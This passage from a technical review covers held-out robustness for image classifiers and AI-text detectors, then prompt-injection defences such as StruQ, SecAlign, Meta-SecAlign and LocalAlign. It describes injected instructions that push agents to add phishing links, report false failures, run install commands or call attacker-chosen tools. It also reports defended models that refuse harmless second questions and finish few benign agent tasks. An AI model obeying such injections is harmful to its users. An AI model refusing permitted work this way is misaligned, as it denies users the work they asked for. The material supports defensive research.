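| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ at 0.5 | 20 | 42 |
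| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ at 4/255 | 27 | 22 |

The average drop varies widely between shifts. For the models in the first row, it was 9 points under Gaussian noise, 30 under fog, and 38 on a collection of drawings and other renditions.

More robust models lost more points on held-out tests. The best $\ell_\infty$ model on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.76% on held-in data to an average of 40.14% across new images and new attacks, while the weakest in the main comparison fell from 43.33% to 25.08%. Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, and an extra 27 points of held-in robustness did come with only 15 extra points of held-out robustness. But the best model kept 57% of its held-in score and the weakest kept 58%, so the best model lost more points because it started higher, not because it was more fragile.

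### The linear relation

For each shift, the team fitted a straight line to predict a model's held-out robust accuracy from its held-in robust accuracy. The table shows the lines for the $\ell_\infty$ models on CIFAR-10. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, so 1 means a perfect fit.

| Held-out test | Slope | Intercept | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New image collections | 0.64 | −6.30 | 0.99 |
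| Corruptions | 0.79 | −4.16 | 0.98 |
| Larger $\ell_\infty$ limit, or an $\ell_2$ limit | 0.66 | 13.11 | 0.98 |
| Four attacks of other kinds | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

For the first three rows, the held-in score predicts the average held-out score very well. A slope of 0.64 means that each extra point of held-in robustness goes with about two-thirds of a point on new images. The slope is far lower on some individual shifts. For ImageNet models tested on foggy images it is roughly 0.1, so a ten-point gain in robustness on the original images goes with a gain of about one point on the foggy ones.

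The last row covers attacks that don't limit pixel changes in the usual way. One recolours the picture, one warps it, and two search for changes that are small according to a model of human perception. The $R^2$ of 0.62 is for the average of all four, but the separate values are 0.83 for recolouring, 0.10 for warping, and 0.29 and 0.02 for the two perceptual attacks. A held-in score therefore tells us almost nothing about robustness to some unfamiliar attacks.

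Held-in clean accuracy is no substitute for held-in robust accuracy as a predictor, since on CIFAR-10 it had no evident correlation with held-out robust accuracy. This is consistent with *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which documented linear trends in the clean accuracy of ordinary classifiers but noted that adversarial attacks are an exception, because ordinary training gives models almost no robustness and several defences give them a good deal. The linear trends in OODRobustBench exist because both axes measure robustness.

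The fit also depends on which models are in the collection. The team's own models include many older and smaller architectures, and a wide spread from weak to strong makes a line fit well even if it orders the strongest models badly. With only the published models, $R^2$ fell from 0.83 to 0.49 for recolouring, and from 0.94 to 0.45 for the $\ell_2$ models under Gaussian noise. A developer choosing between two leading models is also comparing within a narrow range, so the held-in score is a much poorer guide.

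### The predicted upper limit

Li and colleagues also used the lines to forecast how well existing methods could ever do. They assumed that the trend continues and put in a perfect held-in score:

$$\text{upper limit} = \text{slope} \times 100 + \text{intercept}$$

For new image collections this gives $0.64 \times 100 - 6.30 = 57.7\%$, and for corruptions 74.8%. The average, 66%, is their limit for $\ell_\infty$ models on new CIFAR-10 images, and the limit for ImageNet models is 43%. Under new attacks, the limit is between 35% and 52% for all three groups of models. They conclude that refining existing methods is unlikely to produce high held-out robustness and that new methods are necessary.

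The forecast extrapolates a long way, since the best of these CIFAR-10 models had a held-in score of only 71%. It also depends on the scale used to fit the line. Work on clean accuracy often fits the line after a logit transformation, as *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes. The logit of an accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%. On that scale, any rising line reaches 100% held-out accuracy at 100% held-in accuracy, so it predicts no ceiling below 100%.

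A logit line that matches the straight line for new image collections at held-in scores of 40% and 70% differs from it by only about one point at 55%. At a held-in score of 90%, however, the straight line gives 51% and the logit line 64%, and at 100% they give 58% and 100%. The exact ceiling is therefore much less certain than an $R^2$ of 0.99 suggests. But on either scale, a model with 90% held-in robustness would still lose a great deal of it on new images.

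### Effective robustness

A model can score well on held-out data because it is better everywhere or because it transfers unusually well. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that separates these cases for clean accuracy, and Li and colleagues adapted it to attacked images. Effective robustness is the held-out score minus the score that the line predicts from the held-in one:

$$R'(f) = R_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(R_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

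Here $f$ is the model, $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are its held-in and held-out robust accuracy, and $\beta$ is the line fitted to many models. A model on the line scores zero, even if it is highly robust.

Take the model that ranked seventieth on held-in data but did so well under new attacks. Its training method, hypersphere embedding (HE), rescales the network's internal features to a fixed length. HE scored 53.84% on held-in data and averaged 46.20% over the six new attacks. Two of those attacks belong to the third row of the table of lines and four to the last row, so the line for the average has a slope of $(2 \times 0.66 + 4 \times 0.37)/6 \approx 0.467$ and an intercept of $(2 \times 13.11 + 4 \times 0.67)/6 \approx 4.82$. It predicts

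$$0.467 \times 53.84 + 4.82 \approx 30.0$$

HE's effective robustness is then $46.2 - 30.0 = 16.2$ points, which agrees with the published 16.22. The same line predicts about 37.8% for the model with the highest held-in score. The model scored 35.80%, so its effective robustness is about −2 points.

| CIFAR-10 model ($\ell_\infty$) | Held-in robust accuracy | Under new attacks | Effective robustness, new attacks | Effective robustness, new images |
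|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 53.52% | 27.89% | −1.94 | −0.88 |
| HE | 53.84% | 46.20% | +16.22 | −0.72 |
| Margin maximisation (MMA) | 41.86% | 35.12% | +10.74 | +0.02 |
| Adaptive smoothing (AS) | 69.50% | 46.71% | +9.41 | −1.03 |
| Variation regularisation (VR) | 49.92% | 34.70% | +6.55 | +1.47 |
| Highest held-in score | 70.76% | 35.80% | About −2 | About −1 |

The model in the last row is better than ordinary adversarial training on every test, but by no more than expected from its held-in score. HE has an ordinary held-in score but exceptional results under new attacks. None of these methods transfers much better than expected to new images. VR comes closest, but its clean accuracy on the original images is only 72.7%, compared with 86.5% for a similar model with ordinary adversarial training.

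Effective robustness should not replace the held-out score. MMA has an effective robustness of almost 11 points under new attacks, yet the model with the highest held-in score does slightly better under those attacks. The measure is more useful for explaining where a gain came from. When a group of models grew from 36 million to 415 million parameters, held-in robustness rose from 60.9% to 64.8%, but robustness under new attacks rose only from 33.6% to 33.9%. Effective robustness fell from +0.4 to −1.2 because nearly all of the improvement was on the held-in test.

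HE's 16 points also need some caution. If HE does about as well as expected on the two attacks with ordinary pixel limits, it must average roughly 45% on the other four, where the line predicts 21%. The line fits those four attacks worst, so large distances from it are less surprising. The check against AutoAttack covered MM5, which the team used for attacks with ordinary pixel limits, but they took their settings for the other four from earlier work. A model would also get a high score for effective robustness if those attacks happened to be bad at finding adversarial examples for it.

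FARE has a smaller held-out gap than TeCoA mainly because its ImageNet score is lower. Effective robustness would correct for that, but two encoders are too few to fit the line it requires. Fitting one would take many robust CLIP encoders with comparable training data, because a held-in score means something different for a model that never trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* addresses this problem for clean accuracy.

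### Models and datasets that break the pattern

A line that fits 706 models well can still be badly wrong for one of them. One published CIFAR-10 model had a held-in robust accuracy of 60.98%. The line for Gaussian noise (slope 0.68, intercept 4.41, $R^2$ 0.86) predicts a fall to 46%, but the model's robust accuracy fell to about 15%. Li and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't explain such outliers, and the model's held-in score would not have identified it as one in advance.

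On some datasets, held-out accuracy falls as held-in accuracy rises. In their study of inverse correlations, Teney and colleagues examined Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose held-out images come from a different hospital. They took ten networks that differed only in their training seed and retrained the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes over the data. For most of the networks, retraining for longer raised held-in accuracy slightly and lowered held-out accuracy.

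The pattern became obvious when they trained another 24,000 last layers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Held-out accuracy first rose with held-in accuracy and then fell. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse relations to some extent. Such a reversal can happen when models rely on a shortcut, such as a picture's background, that is associated with the right class in the held-in data but the wrong one in the held-out data.

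Teney and colleagues also show how a study could miss this inverse relation. It disappeared when they kept only the layers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, because held-in scores were nearly equal while held-out scores differed widely. Their experiments used clean images, so they don't contradict the linear trends in OODRobustBench. But OODRobustBench also compares finished models, so it could have missed a similar reversal during the training of a single defence.

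A comparison between models can also depend on how strong the shift is. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) criticises benchmarks that test a single degree of shift or don't analyse each degree separately. It cites an experiment with three strengths of a misleading pattern in the data. Models trained without labels were generally more robust than models trained with them, and their advantage grew as the shift became stronger. OODRobustBench averages over the five strengths of each corruption, which would hide such a change. For attacks, strength seems to matter less than kind. Raising the $\ell_\infty$ limit from 8/255 to 12/255 left the models close to a line, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, while the warping attack reduced $R^2$ to 0.10.

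### Do the lines hold for newer models?

The models behind these lines date from 2023 or earlier, before web-trained robust models such as ΔCLIP. For web-trained models, some of the tests may not be held out. Li, Klein and colleagues point out in *LAION-C* that web-scale datasets already contain blurred pictures and JPEG artefacts, so most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, a standard test set, are familiar to models trained on such data. OODRobustBench takes its 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C. A web-trained model could therefore lie well above the old line for corruptions without transferring any better to unfamiliar data.

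The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 address related questions but don't refit the lines. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures how well fine-tuned models perform under attack and on familiar objects in new contexts. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) re-examines how attacking the training data affects performance under distribution shift, and finds counterexamples to an earlier conclusion when the attacks are small. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for predicting a model's performance on unlabelled, shifted data, which would help a developer who has held-out inputs but no correct answers for them. The 2024 slopes are best treated as describing the models of that time.

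### When one test set is harder than the other

A held-out score can also be low because the held-out test is harder for every model, including one trained for it. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They trained four kinds of classifier to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, using features such as sentence length and punctuation. Their two datasets were PAN, which has essays, news and fiction, and COLING, which is about 26 times larger and covers more kinds of text, including scientific papers and peer reviews.

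The scores are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that AI wrote) with recall (the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags).

| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
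| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

The held-out gap depends on the direction of transfer. Detectors trained on PAN lose between 19 and 30 points on COLING, while those trained on COLING score about the same on PAN as on COLING, or higher. Pudasaini and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true: COLING's variety may teach detectors more general patterns, and COLING may be the harder test.

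Keeping the test fixed and changing the training data helps to separate them. On COLING, the support vector machine trained on PAN scores only 0.2 points lower than the one trained on COLING, and logistic regression trained on PAN scores one point higher than its COLING-trained version. Almost all of the drop of about 20 points for these two classifiers therefore reflects the test. XGBoost does have a transfer problem, because it scores 11 points lower when trained on PAN than when trained on COLING. On PAN, the detectors trained on COLING score between 13 and 19 points lower than those trained on PAN. By this measure, transfer from COLING to PAN, which had looked good, is worse than transfer from PAN to COLING.

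An F1 of 78 on PAN is not evidence of good transfer, because a detector that called every text AI-written would score about the same. AI wrote 2,312 of the 3,589 texts in PAN's validation set, or 64%, and the published error rates are consistent with the same share in the test data. At that share, such a detector would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 64%, which gives an F1 of 78.4. Three of the four COLING-trained detectors score within two points of that on PAN. They may still have learned something that F1 doesn't reveal, because F1 doesn't count human texts correctly identified as human. The share of human texts they flagged as AI-written would settle this.

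Effective robustness deals with part of the difficulty problem. A harder test set lowers every model's score and the line with them, so each model's distance from the line stays roughly the same. But a low line can have more than one cause. If fog makes pictures harder to recognise and every defence also fails to transfer to fog, both effects lower the line, and a model with an effective robustness of zero may still have a serious transfer problem that all the others share. Separating the two effects would require training a defence on foggy pictures and evaluating it on the same test images.

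## Prompt-injection training tested on unseen tasks and agents

A held-out test that is too hard can make a defence look as if it fails to transfer, but tests of prompt injection are often too easy. The undefended model already resists most of the attacks, so a low attack success rate (ASR) for the defended model shows very little. This matters for StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, three related defences trained on general instructions. Meta-SecAlign, the latest, has also been tested on agents, which are language models that read documents and call software tools to complete a task.

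### Training a model to obey one field

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) divides the model's input into an instruction field and a data field. Before the input reaches the model, a small program marks the start of each field with reserved tokens. It also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so that an attacker can't forge a new instruction field.

The model then has to learn what the fields mean. StruQ fine-tunes it on a public set of instructions and answers, and leaves half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter of them, it appends an instruction from some other training example to the data. In the last quarter, it puts a fake answer before the appended instruction, as if the real task were already finished. The target is always the answer to the real instruction. If $x$ is the attacked input and $y_w$ the right answer, the loss is

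$$L_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Fixed, hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against the study's two models before StruQ training and at most 2% of the time afterwards.

This loss raises the probability of the right answer but does not include the attacker's answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) point out in *SecAlign* that this would hardly matter for a classifier with a few classes, because raising the probability of one class lowers that of the others. But a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can write $V^L$ different answers of length $L$, so the right answer can become more likely while the attacker's answer stays almost as likely as before.

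SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. In one harmless example, the instruction field asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data field contains "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred answer $y_w$ is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is an account of yoga's origins. The yoga question is taken from another training example, so nobody has to write attacks or judge answers by hand.

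The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers also use to fit models to human preferences. It measures how far training has changed the log-probability of an answer $y$:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one:

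$$L_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. At the start, the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training leaves the recipe as likely as before but lowers the log-probability of the yoga answer by 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. In an experiment on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the attacker's answer was −140 after StruQ training and −300 after SecAlign.

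SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that this teaches the model the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction comes last. For an agent, the last instruction may be the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign puts the injection at the start of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%, and uses a fake answer in the remaining 10%. It also has the undefended model write both answers in each pair, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style.

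On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents, the shortcut gave SecAlign's version of Llama-3.3-70B an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.0%, compared with 1.9% for Meta-SecAlign. But an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked, and SecAlign's version completed only 6.2% of the harmless tasks.

### From general instructions to agents

Chen and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign on 19,157 pairs built from Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. They tested it on other collections, including agent benchmarks.

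| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Attacked cases | When an attack counts as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | Follow a general instruction using some data | 208 | The answer begins with "Hacked" under any of six attacks |
| SEP | The same, with a different injection in each case | 9,160 | A telltale word appears under any of six attacks |
| TaskTracker | The same, with injections at various places in the data | 31,134 | A judge model finds an answer to the injected instruction |
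| InjecAgent | Handle the result of one tool call | 1,054 | The agent calls the attacker's chosen tool |
| AgentDojo | Complete a task with several tool calls | 949 | The agent calls the attacker's chosen tool |

Researchers disagree about whether AlpacaFarm is held out. The SecAlign paper describes AlpacaFarm and Cleaned Alpaca as datasets from different domains with no examples in common, but *LocalAlign* (Gong, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats AlpacaFarm as in-distribution. The source and the wording of the attack are new, but the type of task is the same as in training, so AlpacaFarm is a weak test of transfer. InjecAgent and AgentDojo also change the type of task.

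The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for two sizes of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. It gives the reduction in ASR in percentage points and as a share of the undefended ASR.

| | Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | With Meta-SecAlign | Reduction | Qwen3-4B, undefended | With Meta-SecAlign | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 100% | 0% | 100 points (100%) | 100% | 1.0% | 99.0 points (99%) |
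| SEP | 98.9% | 6.4% | 92.5 points (94%) | 97.3% | 5.8% | 91.5 points (94%) |
| TaskTracker | 30.8% | 0.1% | 30.7 points (over 99%) | 13.9% | 0.2% | 13.7 points (99%) |
| InjecAgent | 22.9% | 2.3% | 20.6 points (90%) | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.6 points (48%) |
| AgentDojo | 26.7% | 2.2% | 24.5 points (92%) | 3.4% | 0.7% | 2.7 points (79%) |

For the larger model, the absolute reduction on AgentDojo is about a quarter of the one on AlpacaFarm, but the undefended model followed only 26.7% of the AgentDojo attacks, which limits how large the reduction could be. The relative reduction is therefore a better measure of transfer. It is at least 90% on every benchmark, which is good evidence that training on recipes and general questions also protects an agent against fixed attacks. Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results, with ASR falling from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo.

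On AlpacaFarm, the attacker gets six tries at making the model print one word, while on AgentDojo the attacker uses one style of attack and must trigger a particular tool call. The undefended scores therefore don't show that agents are safer than chatbots.

A model can also be protected on agent tasks but not on general instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 0.2% on AgentDojo but 52.6% on SEP. Chen and colleagues include results for commercial models only as reference points, because the companies may add hidden defences around the models.

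Optimised attacks generally succeed far more often than fixed ones against these defences, so a low success rate for fixed attacks is not evidence of security against a determined attacker.

### The floor effect

With Meta-SecAlign, the small Qwen model has a lower ASR than the large one on both agent benchmarks. But even without the defence, the small model followed only 3.4% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 3.3% on InjecAgent. These rates are so close to zero that they leave little room for improvement, which is known as a floor effect. The small model's lower ASR therefore doesn't show that the defence worked better on it.

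Successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from about 32 to about 7 out of 949. That is probably a real improvement, but the undefended model had already resisted the other 917 attacks, so those cases provide no evidence that the defence stops attacks. Relative reductions don't solve this problem, because they can also depend on few cases. The 48% reduction on InjecAgent comes from a difference of about 17 cases, and a few more or fewer would change it noticeably.

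The floor effect is worse on WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse websites. Attackers got the undefended Llama-3.3-70B to complete their task in 2 of 84 cases, and the defended model in none. The 95% confidence interval for the defended model runs from 0% to 4.3%, which includes the undefended score of 2.4%. WASP also counts cases where the agent starts on the attacker's task without finishing it. A reduction is easier to detect on this measure because the undefended model's rate is higher, at 20.2%, compared with 1.2% for the defended model.

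One reason an undefended agent may resist attacks is that it isn't capable enough to carry them out. Qwen3-4B completed 43.3% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% for Qwen3.6-27B, and it may also have failed at some of the attacker's tasks. Among three undefended Llama models, the most capable had the highest ASR on every benchmark that Chen and colleagues compared. Capability doesn't fully explain resistance, though, since the much larger Llama-4-Scout had an undefended ASR of only 1.0% on InjecAgent.

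The test set-up can also lower the undefended model's ASR. In most of the agent tests, Chen and colleagues repeated the user's request after the tool's output, which is itself a simple defence. Without this reminder, the undefended Llama-3.3-70B's ASR rose from 53.8% to 86.0% on InjecAgent and from 14.7% to 23.0% on AgentDojo. With Meta-SecAlign, it rose only to 2.1% and 2.3%, respectively. Removing the reminder therefore shows the training's effect more clearly.

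Gong and colleagues got very different results for a Qwen3-4B model on InjecAgent. The highest ASR among several fixed attacks was 76.0% without a defence and 43.5% with Meta-SecAlign. This 43% relative reduction is close to the 48% in Chen and colleagues' test, but the defended model's ASR in that test was only 1.7%. Gong and colleagues had to train their own copy of the defended model, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the low ASR in Chen and colleagues' test didn't establish that the small model was secure.

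### Tests by other groups

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested SecAlign++, an improved version of SecAlign by SecAlign's original developers, on 13 document tasks such as answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. The injected instructions were more realistic than telling the model to output "Hacked". They were to add a phishing link or an advertisement, or to tell the user falsely that a service had failed or that their access had ended.

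With SecAlign++, two fixed attacks succeeded 7% and 4% of the time on average. On twelve of the tasks, neither succeeded more than 11% of the time, but on MultiNews, where the model summarises news articles, they succeeded 37% and 20% of the time. MultiNews wasn't unusually vulnerable without a defence. The stronger attack succeeded 86% of the time there and 89% on GovReport, another summarising task, but SecAlign++ reduced the GovReport rate to 6%. The averages alone don't show the failure on MultiNews, and the paper doesn't explain it.

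The agent results in *PIArena* are harder to interpret. On AgentDojo, ASR was 42% without a defence and 0% with SecAlign++. But the undefended agent ran on GPT-4o, a closed model. SecAlign++ changes a model's weights, which outside researchers can't do to GPT-4o, so the two scores must come from different models. The SecAlign++ agent also completed only 19% of the harmless tasks, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, so some attacks may have failed because the agent wasn't able to carry them out.

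AgentDojo results may also overstate how well this type of defence works. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something new. The data in existing agent benchmarks also rarely contains instructions worth following, such as a checkout page that tells a customer to log in. A model can therefore ignore every instruction in the data with little loss in task performance, which is what StruQ and its successors train it to do. *AgentDyn* has 60 tasks, all of which include helpful instructions from third parties, and 560 attacked cases. In Geng and colleagues' test on *AgentDyn*, SecAlign++ again had a low ASR, at 4%, but completed only 7% of the tasks.

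### LocalAlign and the choice of wrong answers

Gong and colleagues think that earlier training fails to generalise because its wrong answers are too easy to reject. In their example, a model must read a weather forecast and answer true or false. The right answer is "True", and a typical injected instruction asks for a multiplication whose result is "98". A model can learn to avoid "98" without learning to resist an instruction that leads to "False". They call this a loose boundary around the right answer. A real attacker might well want a wrong answer close to the right one, such as a recommendation for a different product.

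To test this, they measured how far each of 6,133 attackers' answers was from the right answer in the context of the task, and how likely a model with SecAlign-type training was to produce it. Nearer answers tended to be more likely, but the correlation was only −0.22, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in likelihood. This is weak support for the diagnosis. Their training experiments provide better evidence.

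LocalAlign has three stages:

1. It starts with Meta-SecAlign training, so that the model already tends to follow the trusted instruction.
2. The model writes a new injected instruction for each training example. The instruction must be the same broad type of task as the real one and use the same data, but have a meaningfully different answer.
3. Further preference training gives more weight to pairs that the model finds hard to separate.

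For the third stage, LocalAlign computes the margin $m_i$, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the attacker's answer. It then sets a separate $\beta$ for each example:

$$\beta_i = 0.1 \times \exp\!\left(\tanh\frac{\mu - m_i}{s}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the current batch. An example with an average margin keeps the usual value of 0.1. One with a margin a standard deviation below average gets about 0.21, and no example can go below 0.037 or above 0.27.

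On AlpacaFarm, fixed attacks against Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 89.4% of the time without a defence, 9.1% with StruQ, 1.4% with Meta-SecAlign and 0% with LocalAlign. If this test used the usual 208 cases, LocalAlign stopped only three more attacks than Meta-SecAlign. On the six datasets that Gong and colleagues consider out-of-distribution, they compared LocalAlign with Meta-SecAlign but not with StruQ, and the differences were much larger.

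| ASR under the best fixed attack | Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign | Qwen3-4B, undefended | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% | 2.0% |
| Qasper (questions about research papers) | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 81.1% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 43.5% | 4.6% |
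| SEP | 91.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.4% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| Open-Prompt (various language tasks) | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

On Llama, the undefended attack success rate is above 70% on every benchmark, so there is no floor effect. Meta-SecAlign removes nearly all successful attacks on SEP and Open-Prompt but fewer than half on HotpotQA and Qasper. Its training therefore transfers well to some unfamiliar tasks and poorly to others. On Qwen, the undefended rate on Qasper is only 4%, and this floor effect makes the drop to 2% hard to interpret.

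Gong and colleagues also removed one stage of LocalAlign at a time, using Llama. Without the nearby wrong answers, ASR was 24.0% on HotpotQA, 27.0% on Qasper and 21.5% on InjecAgent. These results support their diagnosis, most clearly on InjecAgent, where the rest of the method didn't improve on Meta-SecAlign. But the HotpotQA and Qasper scores are well below Meta-SecAlign's 44% and 45%, so the extra training and the weighting probably contribute a good deal. The team compared versions of the method on the same six datasets, so if those comparisons guided the final design, the held-out scores are somewhat too favourable.

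None of this training helps much when the attacker plants false information instead of an instruction. On three sets of questions with corrupted sources, the average attack success rate was 60.0% without a defence, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign. These attacks lie outside LocalAlign's main threat model, and training a model to follow instructions only from the right field doesn't teach it to recognise false information.

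### Instruction hierarchies with more than two levels

AI companies train models to follow a more general version of the same rule, called an instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's version, system messages outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's, and tool outputs rank last. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones.

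In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind. A high-ranking message might require an answer in a certain format or forbid the model to reveal a PIN, and a short program checks whether the answer complies. A second model writes the conflicting message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it if the attack fails. This is closer to the min-max objective of adversarial training than SecAlign is, because the attacks adapt as the model improves. Some training tasks penalise needless refusals.

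The scores below are the share of cases in which the model resisted.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test for agents | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 (prompt injection and other conflicts) | 88% | 91% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten conflicts | 82% | 89% |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
| Internal conversations, system against user | 84% | 95% |
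| Internal conversations, system against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Gandalf passwords, system against user | 99% | 99% |

OpenAI built both the training attacks and the test in the first row, so the strong apparent transfer from simple rules about text to agents that can send emails may partly reflect similarities between the two. On CyberSecEval 2, which researchers outside OpenAI built, training removed only a quarter of the remaining failures. Gandalf has a ceiling effect, since a model that already resists 99% of attacks can't improve much. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the Gandalf and TensorTrust tasks resemble some of the training tasks. Training did not improve performance on conflicts between system and developer messages, even though there was room for improvement.

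Training can transfer even when the data looks nothing like real use. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, built 9,544 artificial conflicts between two text-processing instructions. In one, the system instruction is to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right answer puts the user's instruction inside tags and does not follow it. As in SecAlign, the model learns from pairs of right and wrong answers.

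They tested the result on four benchmarks with unseen conflicts, including injected instructions in tool outputs, and reported a ratio:

$$\text{conflict resistance} = \frac{\text{performance with a conflict}}{\text{performance without one}}$$

Conflict resistance is a model's task completion rate under conflict divided by its normal completion rate, so a model that completes 60% of tasks normally and 45% under conflict would score 75%. Like the ratio of robust to clean accuracy for image models, this roughly separates resistance from general ability. After training, average conflict resistance rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 points for Google's Gemma4-12B. In one test, a file in a code repository contained an instruction to run an installation command. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the trained one summarised the file and asked the user first.

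Adding the artificial conflicts to part of an existing NVIDIA training set also helped, by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma. But the combined set was 2.5 times as large, so some of the gain could come from having more examples. A control with the same number of extra examples of the older kinds would show how much the new type of conflict contributes.

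## Refusals and lost accuracy on harmless tasks outside the defence data

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so a held-out test also needs harmless inputs from outside the defence's training data. These should include realistic requests that resemble attacks as well as ordinary text. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector can score well on attacks and everyday prompts while blocking such requests.

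Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because attacks are rare. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, fine-tuned a DeBERTa detector that flagged about 1% of familiar harmless prompts. They calculate that with 999 harmless prompts for every attack, only 7% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* provides the most direct evidence for defences that change the language model itself. Li and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B without a defence, with StruQ and with SecAlign. They tested whether three surface features could make a defended model reject harmless text: a late position in the prompt, words common in attacks, and an unfamiliar topic.

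### Two questions in one prompt

The position test joins two unrelated questions from the same benchmark and scores each answer separately. The questions come from MMLU (57 subjects), GPQA (expert-level science) and AIME (a mathematics competition). The pairing is random, so the second questions should be no harder than the first.

| MMLU questions in pairs | First refused | Second refused | First answered correctly | Second answered correctly |
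|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

The pattern was the same on GPQA. On Llama, the refusal rate for the second question rose from 8% to 66% with StruQ and to 50% with SecAlign. On Mistral, it rose from 16% to 34% with StruQ and to 74% with SecAlign.

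Li and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they couldn't extract an answer, including when the model left a blank, skipped a question or formatted its reply badly. By this measure, the undefended Mistral refused 24% of the first GPQA questions, more than either defended version did, probably because of formatting problems. But formatting alone can't easily explain a jump from 6% to 90% between two questions in the same prompt.

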